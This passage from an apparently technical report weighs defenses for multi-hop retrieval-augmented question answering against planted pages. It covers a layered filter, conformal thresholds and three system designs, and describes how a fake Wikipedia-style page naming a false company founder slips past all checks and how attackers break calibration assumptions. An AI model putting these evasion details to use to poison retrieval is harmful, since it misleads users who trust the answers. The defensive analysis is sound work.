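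This result comes from mainly single-hop questions, and the evidence from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, is mixed. Adding the third layer raised accuracy there from 34 to 45 percent against the reworded attack. But against the ordinary attack, which repeats the question word for word, adding it raised the attack success rate from 12 to 31 percent. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the third layer discarding genuine passages from multi-hop evidence. They also describe a HotpotQA failure in which a planted page imitated a Wikipedia article, changed only the answer entity, and passed all three layers. A page naming Vey as the founder could pass the same way.

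With gating, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree, which happened on 21 percent of HotpotQA queries. This cuts its average running time to between 3.4 and 4 seconds per query. If a three-hop system ran TRIS at each hop and the rate stayed the same, about half of its questions would trigger the third layer at least once. The 15 percent success rate was measured with the third layer running on every query, so it doesn't show how well the gated version resists the attack.

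The number of retrieved passages also matters. The attack on Natural Questions succeeded 3 to 4 percent of the time with 10 or more passages, but 85 to 93 percent of the time with five, because the clustering is unreliable on so few. Many hop-by-hop systems retrieve only five passages per search, so they would have to retrieve more before using TRIS.

### Setting thresholds by conformal calibration

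Most checks produce a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from labeled examples, with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied it to answers from a system that searched up to three times.

1. The system answers a set of calibration questions, and a model splits each answer into single claims.
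2. Each claim c gets a score based on the question x and the retrieved documents d. The score is the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d), where sim is cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero.
3. A model labels each claim as supported or not, using the documents and the reference answer.
4. For each question, the procedure finds the lowest threshold that leaves only supported claims.
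5. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and, in the standard formula, takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

On a new question, the system removes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold. This guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the remaining answer contains no unsupported claim. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time. For a 95 percent target, the formula gives the highest of the 30 thresholds, so the filter's strictness depends on a single difficult question.

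The filter met its target mostly by deleting content, and an answer left empty counts as fully supported. Without the filter, 56 to 76 percent of answers were fully supported. With a 95 percent target, that share rose to 96 to 97 percent, but only 4 to 31 percent of claims survived and only 10 to 51 percent of answers had any content left. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, raising the target from 80 to 95 percent cut the share of answers with any content from 79.8 to 10.8 percent. Among answers that still had content, the fully supported share rose only from 76.9 to 78.5 percent.

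The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from the same source. An attacker breaks this condition by adding pages that were absent during calibration. The score also favors a planted page that resembles the question and states its claim plainly. Suppose the page naming Vey has similarities of 0.9 to the question and 0.95 to the claim, which gives a score of 0.86. If the page naming Toll has similarities of 0.7 and 0.8, its score is 0.56. A threshold of 0.6 would keep the false founder and remove the true one. Calibrating on attacked questions would help only against attacks like those in the calibration set.

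The same method can control false alarms more safely. The operator runs a check on clean questions and records each question's highest alarm score across its hops. With 199 clean questions and a 5 percent limit, the threshold is the 190th lowest of these scores. The check will flag at most about 5 percent of future clean questions of the same kind, however many hops they have, because the calibration already includes every hop. This guarantee doesn't depend on what attacked questions look like, but it doesn't cover how many attacks the check will catch. The operator should recalibrate when the collection or the mix of questions changes.

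### A private company collection with known provenance

The times and flag rates in the three designs below are invented planning figures, and none of the combinations has been tested as a whole.

A company that controls its own collection should do most of the work before anyone asks a question. The upload system records every page's source root, and the company lists its trusted registers. At each hop, the model lists every candidate it finds in the passages, and the system looks up their roots. The model can list the candidates in its normal reading call, without a separate call.

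A closed-book check is poorly suited to private facts. Munir and colleagues tested TRIS on 10 questions about events after the model's training. The third layer, the closed-book check, removed none of the 50 genuine passages, and the first two layers did all the filtering. On private files, the check would probably take time without adding protection.

The system flags a hop if it finds two candidates, or if the only candidate comes from a page without a recognized root. It then searches up to twice for a deciding record, as Zhao and colleagues do, and requires a second source root unless the fact is in a trusted register. If each hop takes 2 seconds, each lookup 0.05 seconds and each repair 12 seconds, and the system flags 8 percent of hops, a three-hop question takes 9 seconds on average, compared with 6 without the defense. About 22 percent of clean questions would need at least one repair.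 If 30 percent of the flagged hops end without a second root, the system abstains on about 7 percent of clean questions.

The main remaining risk is an employee with a recognized identity who plants a fact that no other page contradicts. High-stakes answers should therefore require two roots at every hop.

### An open-web research agent

An agent that searches the open web has little reliable information about where pages come from, and anyone can publish one. But its users may accept a wait of several minutes, and the model's training data will cover more of the facts. At each hop, the agent can therefore read ten passages separately, take a vote on the resulting names, and answer the sub-question without documents. This takes 11 model calls per hop instead of one, or 66 for a six-hop question, but the calls at each hop can run in parallel.

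Pages with the same publisher or an obvious common source should share one vote, and unfamiliar sites should count only as leads for further searches. When the vote is close or contradicts a confident closed-book answer, the agent searches for a premise that distinguishes the candidates. The program, not the model, decides when the agent may stop. Before the agent accepts a bridge fact, a separate call checks that some page states the link, to guard against misleading emphasis.

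Genuine web pages often disagree, so flags will be common. A six-hop question would take 87 seconds on average instead of 30 if each hop takes 5 seconds, the parallel checks add 2 seconds per hop, and 30 percent of hops are flagged for a 25-second repair. Repairing every hop would raise the total to 192 seconds. An attacker who runs several established sites could still win a vote, so the finished answer should name any bridge fact that rests on a single publisher.

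### A low-latency assistant

An assistant that must answer within 3 seconds has almost no time for checks. In Kang and Li's tests, even the fastest hop-by-hop method took a median of 4.6 seconds, so the assistant may need a faster model or fewer hops before it can add any.

The assistant's best protection is to search a smaller collection. Leaving out pages that anyone can edit, and pages without a recognized root, adds no delay when a user asks a question, but the assistant will be unable to answer some questions. The operator can also run slower checks overnight on the most common sub-questions and store the facts that pass. The assistant can then look up a stored fact, such as who founded Halden Optics, instead of searching for it.

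For other sub-questions, there is time only for a root lookup and perhaps a fast filter such as CoordGuard, despite its weakness against a single planted page. When a check raises a flag, the assistant can tell the user it couldn't confirm the answer and offer to send a checked one later. It should not attempt a repair. With two hops and a false positive rate of 1 percent per hop, about 2 percent of clean questions would be flagged and take the slower route.
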